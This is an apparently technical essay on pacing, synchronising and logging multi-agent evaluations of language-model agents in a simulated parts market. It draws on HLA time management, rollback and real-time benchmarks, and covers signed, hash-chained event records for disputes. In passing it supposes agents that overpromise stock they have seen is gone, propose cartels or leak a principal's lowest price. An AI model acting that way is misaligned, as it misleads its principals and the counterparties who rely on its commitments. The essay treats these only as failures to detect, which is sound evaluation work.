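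HLA provides conservative synchronisation as a service. To move to a later time, a federate sends the RTI a time advance request. The RTI delivers the messages due by then in time-stamp order, and grants the request once no earlier message can arrive.

A federate can be time-regulating, which means that others must wait for it, or time-constrained, which means that it must wait for others. It can also be both or neither. In the market, the buyers' agents would be both. A program that only recorded events could be constrained but not regulating, so it would receive all events in order without delaying the other federates.

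Crues and Dexter, in *A Discussion of Time Management Concepts and Time Constraint Equations*, explain how NASA's simulations of space systems use these services and point out that a federation can run only as fast as its slowest regulating member. In one of their examples, a federate advances in steps of 25 milliseconds and needs about 12 milliseconds per step for its calculations, which leaves a comfortable margin. A language-model agent's response time is far less predictable. If an agent usually answers in 4 seconds but sometimes spends 70 seconds on a web search, the market will stop for 70 seconds whenever that happens.

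Crues and Dexter say time management is probably one of HLA's least understood and least used services. Many simulations don't need it. HLA can also deliver messages in the order they arrive, without waiting, and Fujimoto explains that training exercises normally use this option because low delay is more important for them than perfect order. Simulations for analysis usually need time-stamp order, partly so that repeated runs give the same results.

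### What zero lookahead does

If A's agent could react instantly, its lookahead would be 0. In the earlier example, the seller's limit would fall from 11.5 to 10.0, A's current time. No one else could safely move past 10.0 until A did, because A might still place an order dated 10.0 that affected them all.

If every participant in the market has zero lookahead, they all wait for the one furthest behind, then for the next one, and so on. Strassburger (2015), in *HLA-Based Optimistic Synchronization with SLX*, calls this quasi-sequential execution. If four agents each need 4.2 seconds for a step, a round takes about 17 seconds instead of 4.2. Null messages fail completely if a loop of participants all have zero lookahead, because none can guarantee the next one anything beyond the current time.

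Agents take time to think, and Fujimoto and Weatherly list reaction time as a source of lookahead. If a tank needs at least 500 milliseconds to respond to its operator, its simulator can guarantee 500 milliseconds of lookahead. But the guarantee has to hold for the fastest possible reaction, so knowing that an agent takes 4 seconds on average isn't enough. A participant might switch to a faster model, or let an ordinary program answer routine messages in a few milliseconds. The environment's operator can rely on a minimum reaction time only if the rules enforce it.

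### Running ahead and rolling back

Optimistic synchronisation avoids the wait. Each participant processes events as soon as it has them, saves its state regularly, and returns to a saved state if an event that should have been processed earlier arrives late. The best-known version is Time Warp.

Suppose the seller's software has reached 12.0 seconds and has sold 70 units to B on an order dated 11.8. A's order for 60 units, dated 11.0, then arrives. The software restores the state from before B's purchase, with 100 units in stock, and sends B an "anti-message" that cancels the confirmation. It then fills A's order and refuses B's, because only 40 units remain. If B has already booked a truck, B's software must also roll back and cancel the booking, so one late message can force several participants to undo their work.

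The system cannot undo some actions, such as printing a document. It therefore calculates global virtual time, the earliest time that any future rollback could reach. It releases an irreversible action only after global virtual time has passed the action's timestamp, and it can then delete older saved states.

Rolling back requires a copy of everything that could affect what happens next. When Strassburger added optimistic synchronisation to a commercial simulation package, this copy included the position of the random-number generators and logs of every message sent and received. The package could store about 3,500 states before it slowed down, which was plenty for small test models. Most commercial packages had no way to save their state.

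Rolling back a language-model agent would take more work. The harness would have to restore the model's context (the conversation and results it works from) and any memory files the agent had edited. It would also have to withdraw the agent's messages and roll back every agent that had read one. Each of these agents would then need new inference. If B's agent had taken three steps since the cancelled confirmation, repeating them would take about 13 seconds at 4.2 seconds a step, and B would pay for the tokens twice. The second attempt might also go differently, because models often give different answers to the same input.

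Competing companies also have a reason to keep information that a rollback should erase. If the seller's agent reveals its lowest price in a message that the operator later withdraws, A gains by remembering that price. The operator can't check that A has really restored the old context, because it treats each agent as a black box. Full rollback therefore seems a poor choice for a market of rivals, although simulators that belong to cooperating military units don't have this problem.

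A more limited form could still help. Fujimoto describes systems that let a participant run ahead but hold its messages until they are safe to send. Similarly, an agent could start thinking before the operator knows that the agent's information is final, and the operator could hold the resulting order. If nothing relevant changed, the operator would release it with no extra wait. If something did change, only that agent would have to repeat its work, because nobody else had seen the order. If 10% of attempts were outdated, including repeats, the agent would need about 11% more model calls (1/0.9 = 1.11). The participant would still have to restore the agent's context honestly, but any messages from others in the discarded step would be ones they had really sent.

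### Running agents out of order

Many agents go long periods without affecting one another, so they don't need to wait for one another. *AI Metropolis* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to speed up a simulated town where 25 language-model agents walk around, talk and follow daily routines. The original program moved all the agents forward together in steps of 10 simulated seconds. Most agents had little to do in each step but had to wait for the busiest ones. Even when the program let agents call the model in parallel, it averaged fewer than two calls at a time. Yet each agent actually depended on an average of only 1.85 agents from the previous step, including itself.

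AI Metropolis works out who must wait from the distance between agents. An agent can see only a certain number of squares around it, and both agents and information move at a limited speed. An agent at step s must wait for another at an earlier step r if the distance between them is no more than

(s − r + 1) × maximum speed + range of sight

Conservative synchronisation can derive its lookahead from the distance between agents. If agents have a range of 4 squares and move at most 1 square per step, an agent at step 20 must wait for one at step 15 when they are within 6 × 1 + 4 = 10 squares of each other. If the second agent is 30 squares away, the first need not wait, because nothing the second does in its current step can reach it in time to matter. Agents at the same step that are close enough to interact must move forward together.

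AI Metropolis ran between 1.3 and 4.15 times as fast as a version in which all agents moved in step but could call the model in parallel. The largest gain came with 500 agents on eight graphics processors during a busy simulated hour. With the original 25 agents and the same hardware, a full simulated day ran 1.67 times as fast. Xie and colleagues also calculated an ideal schedule from complete recordings of which agents had interacted, information that a live system could not have in advance. AI Metropolis reached about 75% of that schedule's speed for the full day with 25 agents, and 97% in its larger tests.

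These experiments replayed recorded movements and model calls, so they measured scheduling speed. They did not test whether fresh runs would produce the same behaviour. The recorded replies averaged only 22 tokens. Agents that reason at length would take longer, and their response times could differ more, which might increase the gain from not waiting.

A market with four participants would gain much less, because both buyers depend on the same stock count. A larger market with hundreds of unrelated suppliers could let separate groups of traders run ahead of one another. But the distance rule needs a limit on how fast influence can spread. In the town, walking speed sets that limit, but agents in a market can message anyone at once. Unless messages take a minimum amount of simulation time, the rule would have to treat every agent in the market as close to every other.

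### Adding a delay to the rules

The operator can create lookahead by delaying every message and order. If each one reaches the other agents two simulated seconds after its sender submits it, every agent has a lookahead of 2.0 seconds. An agent at 10.0 seconds cannot affect anyone before 12.0, so the others can continue up to that point while its model generates a response. But the delay adds up in a negotiation, where ten alternating messages would take at least 20 simulated seconds.

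Another option is a batch window, in which the operator collects the orders that agents submit during, say, five simulated seconds and processes them together at the end. The agents can run in parallel because none sees the others' orders until the window closes. An agent's lookahead is the time left in the window, so it shrinks from five seconds to zero and resets when the next window opens.

Within a window, the order of arrival doesn't matter, so a faster network gives no advantage. The operator needs another rule for dividing scarce goods. If A wants 60 units and B wants 70, and both will accept part of an order, the operator could divide the seller's 100 units in proportion to the amounts requested, giving A 46 and B 54. A lottery or an auction would also work. Each rule encourages different behaviour. Under proportional sharing, for example, both buyers have a reason to ask for more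 than they need.

Different events can have different delays. A truck that needs at least four hours to reach a buyer gives the carrier four hours of lookahead for deliveries. But HLA gives each federate a single lookahead value, so if one federate contained both the truck and the carrier's agent, its lookahead would be limited to the agent's two seconds. Running them as separate federates would let the truck simulation run hours ahead while the agent continued to negotiate.

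An imposed delay is harmless only if it doesn't affect the behaviour under test. *Magentic Marketplace* found that agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. A batch window that delivered all the proposals together could hide that tendency, and the results would be misleading if the real market passed on each proposal as soon as it was made. A delay is less risky where the real market already works in batches or its participants rarely respond within a few seconds. The operator can check the effect of a delay by repeating some runs with delays of one, two and five simulated seconds. If prices or the number of completed deals change noticeably, the delay is too long for that test.

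## Real-time and non-real-time evaluation

Even if an operator delays every order by two simulated seconds, it must still decide how long a simulated second lasts and whether simulation time passes while an agent is thinking. In a real-time evaluation, simulation time keeps pace with wall-clock time, so an offer can lapse before an agent has decided. In a non-real-time evaluation, the two are not tied together, and the operator can, for example, freeze the market until every agent has answered. The choice often changes which agent does best. A test can capture the effect of slow thinking without running in real time, as long as it counts agents' thinking time as simulation time. Real time is essential mainly when people or live services take part.

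### Five ways to pace a test

In *real time*, one simulated second lasts one second. According to Fujimoto and Weatherly, DIS exercises always run this way because they can include human crews and real tanks and aircraft. The simulation's own computers must keep up. Crues and Dexter distinguish strict real time, which allows no overruns, from elastic real time, which lets a simulation that has fallen behind catch up. In the made-up market, the operator's server must keep up, because a slow server makes everyone's timing wrong, whereas a slow agent only misses its own chance.

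In *scaled real time*, simulation time runs at a fixed multiple of wall-clock speed. A factor of 2 makes it run twice as fast, and a factor of 0.5 makes it run half as fast.

A simulation that runs *as fast as possible* has no fixed link between simulation time and real time. It jumps from one event to the next as soon as the computers are ready, so a four-hour delivery may take a millisecond to process. When an agent has to make a decision, the simulation waits for the model, and the operator chooses how much simulation time the decision takes, which could be zero or a fixed step such as two seconds.

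In a *turn-by-turn* test, the world changes only when an agent acts. *ARE* (2025), which describes Meta's Agents Research Environments platform, gives the original Vending-Bench as an example. Time there advances only when the agent acts, and the agent learns of customers' purchases in a batch each simulated morning.

A test with *charged thinking time* pauses the simulation while the model generates its answer, then moves the clock forward by the time assigned to that answer. If the answer is assigned eight seconds, the agent acts in the market eight simulated seconds after observing it.

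| Pacing | What it measures | What it hides | Cost | Who else can take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | The whole service, including slow servers | Which part of the service caused a delay | A simulated day takes a day | People and live services |
| Scaled real time | How results change with more or less time to think | Delays in tools that keep their own pace | Slow motion lengthens every run | People, at an unnatural pace |
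| As fast as possible | Decisions over long periods | The effect of thinking time | Mostly model calls | Neither, in practice |
| Turn by turn | The quality of each decision | Missed deadlines, races and outdated information | Mostly model calls | People, but without time pressure |
| Charged thinking time | Quality and delay together | Any delay the charge leaves out | Model calls, plus the work of setting a fair charge | Simulated people and services |

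### An offer that lapses after five seconds

Suppose the seller offers each buyer a separate discount that lapses after five seconds. A's agent takes eight seconds to decide and would save A $120. B's agent decides less well, saving B $80, but takes only two seconds.

| Pacing | A saves | B saves |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by turn | $120 | $80 |
| As fast as possible, with two simulated seconds per decision | $120 | $80 |
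| Real time | $0 | $80 |
| Thinking time charged at the measured speed | $0 | $80 |
| Half speed | $120 | $80 |
| Real time, with A's agent on hardware twice as fast | $120 | $80 |

The agents make the same decisions in every row. A wins when the market pauses while the agents decide, B wins in real time, and A wins again when faster hardware halves its delay to four seconds. Running the market at half speed has the same effect as the faster hardware because the result depends on the ratio of the agent's delay to the time the offer stays open. An operator can therefore estimate the effect of faster hardware by slowing the market, without buying the hardware.

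Halving A's delay would not be enough if both buyers wanted the same units, because B's agent would still answer two seconds sooner. A deadline sets the same limit for everyone, but in a race, a participant whose agent has not changed can lose because another participant upgraded theirs.

### How to charge for thinking

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) counts the time an agent takes to answer as time passing in the simulation. The benchmark runs on Meta's platform and simulates a smartphone with apps such as email, messaging and shopping. In one timed task, the user is due to meet colleagues, and the agent must ask them who will order the cab. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent must order one itself. The platform pauses the simulation while the model generates a response, then advances the clock by the generation time. This keeps the timing realistic even if the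 model's provider has an outage or limits the number of calls. Before the next model call, the harness adds notifications of what has happened in the meantime.

Froger and colleagues also ran the timed tasks in an "instant" mode that removed the delay. GPT-5 on high reasoning effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 8.1% to 26.7%. With the delay included, more reasoning made GPT-5 better at carrying out long series of actions but worse at meeting deadlines:

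| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Long series of actions | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

A company that chose its setting based on the untimed tasks would have picked the worst one for tasks with deadlines. The harness may also have lowered some timed scores, because it made one tool call at a time and a few tasks required several actions at almost the same time.

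Another option is to measure time in tokens. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agents this way in three games: crossing a busy road, Snake, and cooking with a scripted partner. The game advanced one step each time the agent generated a set number of tokens, from 32,000 under the least time pressure to 4,000 under the most. If the agent had not chosen an action by then, the game applied a default, such as continuing in the same direction. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 at 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 at 4,000. When a fast model acted on a slower model's unfinished plans, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

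A token clock gives the same time limit on any computer. It also matched wall-clock time closely on DeepSeek's own service, where each token took about 0.047 seconds, so 8,000 tokens took about six minutes. But Wen and colleagues warn that comparisons between different models may be unfair, since models divide text into tokens differently and have different architectures. If A's model needs 0.01 seconds per token and B's needs 0.05, a 1,000-token answer takes A ten seconds and B fifty. A token clock counts the same time for both, even though the difference could decide a race.

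*Timely Machine* (2026) deliberately removes speed differences. In its text adventure games, each model's time budget is a multiple of that model's own average time per step. If A's agent averages eight seconds per step and B's averages two, a budget of ten steps gives A 80 seconds and B 20. This adjustment is useful for comparing how well agents manage their time, but not for determining which would reach an offer first.

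Charging is harder in a shared environment because the operator knows only when it sent an observation and when the order came back. If it charges for the whole interval, a queue at A's model provider counts against A. If it excuses outages, a participant could claim one whenever its agent is slow. A participant could also understate its token count. The operator should probably charge for the measured interval and allow a rerun only when the model's provider confirms an outage. It must then process orders by their charged times, using the synchronisation methods described earlier.

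### When the world keeps moving

Newer models have not removed the problem. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, a model designed to choose quickly between given options, on six kinds of video game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Progress was scored from 0 to 100. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev about half a second. When the games were paused during each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51.

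Speed alone didn't produce good results either. Another small model, Open-Jev-2B, answered slightly faster than Jev but scored only 1.65, and no model tested without extra instructions averaged more than 16.62. Pan and colleagues also ran the games at 1.5 and 2 times normal speed. Scores generally fell, but they held up fairly well at moderate speeds in a game about timing a bird's flaps, perhaps because agents could schedule several flaps in advance. A trading agent could similarly reduce its delays by deciding beforehand which offers to accept.

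Pan and colleagues distinguish response latency (the wait for the model's answer) from action age (the time between the observation and the moment the action takes effect). The two can differ a lot in a market with batch windows. If an agent answers in two seconds and the window closes three seconds later, its order takes effect using information that is five seconds old.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) varied the pace of 100 small games that require quick use of a mouse and keyboard. GPT-6 Astra on its highest reasoning effort passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused for each decision. At 64 times slower, a ten-second decision takes only about 0.16 seconds of game time. Most of Astra's failures at normal speed were therefore due to lack of time, although it still failed a quarter of the games with pauses. Raising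 its reasoning effort from low to the highest setting improved its pass rate from 58% to 66% on versions of the games that didn't need quick reactions, but only from 8% to 9% on the original games at normal speed.

Whether the environment keeps running while agents think can affect safety even when it has little effect on whether they finish their tasks. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) had eight models navigate simulated cities with pedestrians and traffic. In the hardest setting, they reached their destination in 91.3% of runs when the city froze while they thought, and in 94.1% when it ran in real time. But in real time, the share of runs completed without any collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. Collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per run, and about 84% of the real-time collisions happened while the model was thinking. The model with the fewest collisions also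 changed, from Inkling to Claude Fable.

When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions increased to 62.0 per run. The agents had slightly fewer collisions while moving, but more while standing still and thinking. The frozen and moving cities differed in their instructions as well as their timing, since the instructions for the moving city encouraged shorter moves.

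An environment that pauses during inference must still advance the world after each action. *GTAGym* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1-Sol completed 62.1% of 103 tasks in a 3D game that paused during inference and let the agent hold each key for up to one second. The model completed 66.3% with a limit of half a second and 60.5% with a limit of two seconds. An operator that runs a market turn by turn should therefore publish how much simulated time follows each action.

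### How fast the market changes

Most of these tests involve hazards that appear within seconds, but a parts market may change much more slowly. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) explains how turn-by-turn and real-time evaluation are related. In its turn-by-turn procedure, the environment waits for the agent, applies its action and moves to the next state. In its real-time procedure, the environment waits for a fixed interval, then applies the agent's action if it is ready and no action if it isn't. If the interval is long enough for the agent always to finish, the two procedures are the same. A parts market whose offers stay open until the next day would therefore barely distinguish an agent that takes two seconds from one that takes eight.

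*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) helps show where speed starts to matter. It tests language models that make continual decisions, such as when to pause a call recording while a customer reads out card details. A late answer leaves the recorder running, so the benchmark measures the share of time during which the model's latest decision is correct. This applies an idea from *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020), which introduced a single score for delay and accuracy.

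If an agent is always right but takes L seconds to respond to each change, its score is

1 − (K × L / T)

where T is the length of the test in seconds and K is the number of periods within it that have different correct answers. The formula holds if L is shorter than every such period. Suppose A's agent always decides correctly after eight seconds, and the test lasts ten minutes. If the best decision changes every 200 seconds, there are three periods, and the agent is right 96% of the time. If it changes every 20 seconds, there are 30 periods, and the agent is right only 60% of the time.

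Lin and Wang recorded each model's answers and delays once, with new information arriving every two seconds, then calculated how the same answers would have scored at update intervals from 0.5 to 8 seconds. Astra on low reasoning effort got 99.9% of decisions right when timing was ignored, but averaged 49.5% across those intervals. Jev's score fell from 62.4% to 58.5%. Astra's losses came mostly from outdated answers and Jev's from wrong ones, so a faster computer would help Astra much more.

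This kind of replay takes little compute because it needs no new model calls. It works only because the events in each stream didn't depend on the models' answers. In a negotiation, an earlier reply from A could change the seller's next offer, and the recorded answers would no longer fit. An operator could replay the agents' reactions to a fixed series of prices, but would have to run the agents again to study how they bargain.

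### The agent, the model or the hardware

A real-time test measures a participant's whole service, including its model, instructions, harness and computers, so a better score doesn't show which of these improved.

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed how much a model's performance can depend on the way a company runs it. In its simulated stock exchange, every agent received the same information, and faster agents got better prices. Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model took 1,302 milliseconds per decision and earned 17.2% in a day. When Kang and colleagues stored the model's numbers less precisely, it took 713 milliseconds and earned 26.5%. They tested only two stocks on one day in August 2024, so the returns are weak evidence of real trading profits. The compression also changed the model slightly, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

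Further compression cut the delay to 489 milliseconds but damaged the model so badly that it earned nothing. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, responded in 386 milliseconds and lost 7.25%. Kang and colleagues also had models play the fighting game *Street Fighter*. Its characters can act only about five times a second, so cutting the delay below 200 milliseconds brought no further benefit.

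Training, as well as hardware, affects how well agents use limited time. Schneider and colleagues trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Snake and Frogger, and measured time in tokens so that the computers' speed had no effect. A copy trained on games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward at the fastest pace. A copy trained under gradually increasing time pressure, which also saw new observations while it was still reasoning, lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on unfamiliar ones.

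The harness and instructions also affect performance. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code, its pass rate on the live games rose from 9% to 31%, because its scripts could react between its responses. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it. Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19 with the same model and the same clock. A's agent could also write a script that takes a few milliseconds to accept any offer below $8.50, and a race would then depend on the script rather than on how fast the model responds.

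The score of the whole service is the right one for a company deciding whether to deploy it, provided the service is tested on the same computers and settings it will use once deployed. Otherwise, a participant could pay for faster servers just for the test. To support claims about models, the operator has to hold everything else constant, or at least publish each agent's delays beside its score. Rerunning the test at half speed is a useful check. If A then beats B, as in the example, the operator should not report that B's agent makes better decisions.

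### Which pacing to use

Turn-by-turn tests are the best starting point because they are simple and let participants with modest computers compete on the quality of their decisions. The main objection is that they reward agents for thinking as long as they like, so they may favour a setting that fails in deployment. This matters little if real offers stay open for hours, but if offers last only seconds, a company shouldn't use a turn-by-turn ranking to choose which agent to deploy.

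Running a simulation as fast as possible is most useful for long periods. Forty hours of trading take forty hours in real time, but if each agent makes 200 decisions at 4.2 seconds each and the agents can think in parallel, the model calls take about 14 minutes. A test at this pace could show whether a buyer runs out of stock by Friday, but it would hide the effect of slow replies unless the operator also added thinking time to the simulated clock.

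That combination is probably the best default for a shared environment, because the simulation can skip quiet periods and still let offers lapse while agents think. Its weakness is that the operator must decide how much simulated time the agents' thinking takes, and a bad estimate can produce the wrong winner. The operator should check whether the ranking changes when it halves or doubles those times, much as it would vary a delay in the rules.

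Scaled real time is better for finding the cause of a failure. If an agent fails when the simulation runs at normal speed but succeeds when it runs slower, the agent probably failed for lack of time. The method is misleading when some tools don't slow down with the simulation. At a tenth of normal speed, a ten-second search on the live web takes only one simulated second, so the search looks ten times faster than it is.

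Real-time evaluation includes delays that nobody thought to simulate, but it is slow, and heavy load at one model provider can decide the result. An operator could reduce that risk by repeating the test on different days. Agents may also need a different harness. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) pits agents against each other, and its real-time harness continually fetches the latest state and queries the model without waiting for a turn. It can also send several actions at once to reduce network delays. If a company uses a separate harness for real-time tests, that harness may account for part of the difference between its real-time and turn-by-turn scores.

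### Races, feedback loops and human oversight

A turn-by-turn test can't show which agent would win a race, because the operator's turn order decides the winner. Assigning each agent a simulated thinking delay can, but these delays must vary as much as real ones do. Suppose A's agent takes two to six seconds and B's takes three to seven, with every delay in each range equally likely. If the operator always assigned each agent its average delay, A's agent would always win by a second. If the delays are drawn at random from the full ranges, B's agent wins 28% of the time. The operator could measure real delays in a few real-time sessions and draw from them at random in hundreds of simulated runs.

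The damage from a feedback loop also depends on how fast the agents reply. Suppose the market has two sellers, each agent cuts its price to 1% below its rival's, and a person stops them after a minute. If each reply takes four seconds, the agents make 15 cuts and a $10 part falls to $8.60. If each takes half a second, they make 120 cuts and the price falls to about $3. A turn-by-turn test would reveal the loop but not how much damage it could do before someone noticed. A simulation that advanced its clock by the time each reply takes could estimate the damage well if it also included a realistic delay before the person intervened.

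Human oversight is the strongest reason to use real time. Suppose agents send a manager 30 purchases an hour to approve, and each takes three minutes to check properly. The manager can clear 20 an hour, so the backlog grows by ten an hour. After three hours, a new request has to wait an hour and a half. If the market froze for every approval, no backlog would form. A simulated manager could reproduce the queue, but a real one might start approving purchases without reading them, which is more worrying. Testing for this requires a real person who faces the normal flow of requests for several hours.

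Many other failures are easier to study without a running clock. Whether an agent proposes a cartel, reveals its principal's lowest price or misunderstands a contract depends mainly on what it decides, not how quickly. Turn-by-turn tests let the operator repeat the same situation hundreds of times, which is necessary when the failure is rare. They also let the operator compare agents without mistaking the effects of a slow server for poor judgement.

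Time pressure may still change what agents decide, as well as whether they decide in time. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the share of the longest moves fell from 32.7% to 15.2% when the city kept moving, though the instructions to move cautiously may partly explain this. *AgentTime* (2026) describes two related tests. In one, agents negotiate under real-time deadlines, with different kinds of feedback about the time left. In the other, agents often failed to allow for the age of their information, even when they had timestamps. An agent in a hurry might therefore promise stock without checking that it is still available. If a seller's agent keeps its promises in a frozen market, the operator should repeat some of the negotiations with a short deadline before relying on the result.

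## Event records, repeat runs and attribution of failures

Suppose the seller's agent has only 100 units but promises 60 to buyer A and 70 to buyer B. B ends up short and complains to the operator. With a good event record, the operator can establish who ordered first and what the seller's agent had seen before each promise. The operator needs repeat runs to find out how often the agent would overpromise again, because a language-model agent may act differently each time.

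### What the record should contain

The entry for the moment when the seller's agent accepts A's order might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | Run 12, entry 418 | Whether two logs describe the same event |
| Agent and principal | Sales agent 2, acting for the seller | Which organisation is responsible for the action |
| Action and result | Accept A's order for 60 units at $9 each; succeeded | What the agent tried to do, including failed attempts |
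| State version read | Stock listing, version 7 | Whether the agent used outdated information |
| State version written | Stock listing, version 8 (100 units down to 40) | Which action caused each change |
| Simulation time | Monday, 09:12:30 | Whether the agent met deadlines in the market |
| Wall-clock time | 10:00:04.500 on the operator's clock | How long agents and networks took |
| Causal predecessors | Entry 402, A's order | What led to the action |
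| Software versions | Codes for the model, harness, adapter and instructions | Whether two runs tested the same agent |

The operator can fill in most of these fields itself, but depends on participants for the software versions. A participant that wants to hide which model it uses can supply a code that changes whenever the model does. The list of causal predecessors is partly a guess, because the operator knows which messages it delivered before an action but not which of them influenced the model.

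Each participant also keeps a private trace of its agent, with the instructions, everything the model read, and any reasoning it produced. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details help by asking AI investigators to find the agent and the step responsible for each of 220 failed runs. With the complete trace, the best method that did not rerun anything found the agent in 66% of cases and the step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the general information about the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Without the private traces, an operator would probably lose less accuracy, since it already has every message and tool result it delivered, but it would still lack the agents' instructions.

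Participants should therefore keep their traces in case of a dispute, regardless of who the rules would then allow to read them. They should also keep a record of the configuration in use at the time. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents that stores the prompt, the tool definitions and their recent changes with each confirmed failure. The system also stores the version of the judge that scored the run. In a shared environment, the operator would be responsible for recording that version.

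### Joining and protecting the logs

The operator's record and the participants' private traces cover the same events and are easiest to join using shared identifiers. The operator gives every message and tool call a unique identifier, which each participant's harness copies into its trace. Investigators can then match the entries without relying on timestamps.

The companies also need to know that nobody has altered the logs. Computer security has standard tools for this, although their use in a market of rival agents is so far only a proposal. One is the digital signature. A's harness signs each order with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with A's secret key signed exactly that text. The operator therefore can't change an order for 60 units into one for 160 without making the signature invalid, and A can't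 easily deny having sent the original order.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the text is true, that A's clock was right, or that A's agent signed it rather than an employee or someone who stole the key. It also doesn't prove that A has handed over all its records, because A can sign nine honest entries and leave out the tenth. The operator should therefore sign a receipt for every message it accepts, so that A can produce the receipt if an order later goes missing from the record.

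To make later changes visible, the operator can chain the entries together. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find a second text with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

fingerprintₙ = H(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 402, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. But an operator with the complete log could recalculate the whole chain, so it should send the participants the latest fingerprint every minute or so during the run. The participants can then compare fingerprints to find out whether the operator gave them different histories, without seeing one another's entries. The chain shows only that the record hasn't changed since the operator shared the fingerprint, so it can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

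Participants can protect their private traces in the same way by sending the operator a fingerprint of each trace when the run ends. If the seller later discloses its trace, the others can check that the seller hasn't edited it since.

### A dispute over 130 units

The test rules require the seller to serve buyers in the order they apply. B claims that it applied first and that the seller passed it over to favour A. As evidence, B compares the times in the two buyers' logs, given here in seconds after 10:00:00.

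| Event | Sender's log | Operator's record |
|---|---|---|
| A orders 60 units | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| B orders 70 units | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| The seller's agent accepts A's order, and the stock falls to 40 | | 4.500 |
| The seller's agent tells B that its 70 units are confirmed | | 9.000 |

According to the buyers' logs, B ordered 200 milliseconds before A. But the operator logged the arrival of A's order 350 milliseconds before A logged sending it, so their clocks must disagree. The operator sent an acknowledgement at 0.120, and A logged its arrival at 0.570, 450 milliseconds later. Since no message can arrive before it is sent, A's clock must be between 350 and 450 milliseconds ahead of the operator's. If both messages took equally long, A's clock is 400 milliseconds fast and A sent its order at 0.050. B's clock passes the same check, so B sent its order at 0.250, after A. A's signature would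 not have revealed the error, because A signed the wrong time along with the rest of the order.

In the corrected sequence, the seller served A properly and did not pass B over, but it then promised B 70 units when only 40 remained. B has a fair complaint whatever the cause. The record also shows that the operator had already sent the seller's agent the new stock count, but not whether the count reached the model. The seller's private trace could show that. If the harness dropped the update, the seller needs to repair its harness. If the model read "40" and confirmed 70 anyway, the problem lies in the model or its instructions.

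### Replaying, restarting and running again

The operator replays a record by feeding the logged actions back into the simulated world in their original order. Replay needs no model calls, and it lets the operator check the record or rescore the run under a corrected rule. It can't show what would have happened if the seller's agent had told B the truth, because B's logged replies were to a different message.

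A restart from a snapshot can show this. The operator restores the state saved just before the promise, replaces the message, and lets the live agents continue. A new run begins at the starting state, so the agents may take a different course from the first message onward.

It is easy to take a snapshot that doesn't reproduce the original run when restored. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so any differences had to come from the environment. The restored runs departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of the 24 when it was 20%.

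The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved it, every restored run matched the original. Comparing restored copies with one another or checking only the final scores would have missed the fault, because five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed and the final scores were the same in every case. An operator should therefore compare a restored market with the original run step by step. As with a rollback, the participants must also restore their agents' context and memory.

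### Repeatability

Fujimoto, in *Zero Lookahead and Repeatability in the High Level Architecture*, calls a distributed simulation repeatable if successive runs with the same inputs produce exactly the same outputs. Repeatability lets outside agencies verify a published result and helps programmers find bugs. It is usually easy to achieve on a single computer, as long as the program starts from the same random seeds and doesn't read the real-time clock.

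DIS exercises are not repeatable, because in each run different messages get lost, the rest arrive in a different order, and people act differently. Simulations that process events in time-stamp order can be repeatable if they also handle events with the same time stamp consistently. Fujimoto gives the example of two missiles that hit a target at the same simulated moment. The simulation credits the kill to whichever detonation it processes first, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could favour one weapon every time. Fujimoto therefore wanted the member simulations to break ties, since the RTI has no information about what the events mean.

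The same problem arises if two orders in the market carry the same time. Sorting them by company name would be repeatable, but company A's orders would always come before company B's. A lottery with a recorded random seed would be repeatable and fair. With zero lookahead, however, the RTI cannot guarantee that every event for a given moment has arrived, so the set of orders to sort may be incomplete.

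An operator can make the simulated market repeatable, but probably not the language-model agents in it. Models normally choose each token at random from a weighted list. A participant can make its model always choose the most likely token, but the test would then leave out some of the deployed agent's variation.

The hardware can also change a model's output. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles many requests together may add the numbers in a different order when it is busy. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks. One different word early in a negotiation can then alter every later reply from all four agents.

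The company that runs a model can update or withdraw it, and participants cannot restore the old version through their own settings. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible with hosted models, as it was on the one service they tried. A harness can store the model's replies and return them during a replay, but this works only while the agent's inputs match those of the original run. Once the inputs differ, the operator has to compare how often an outcome occurs over many runs.

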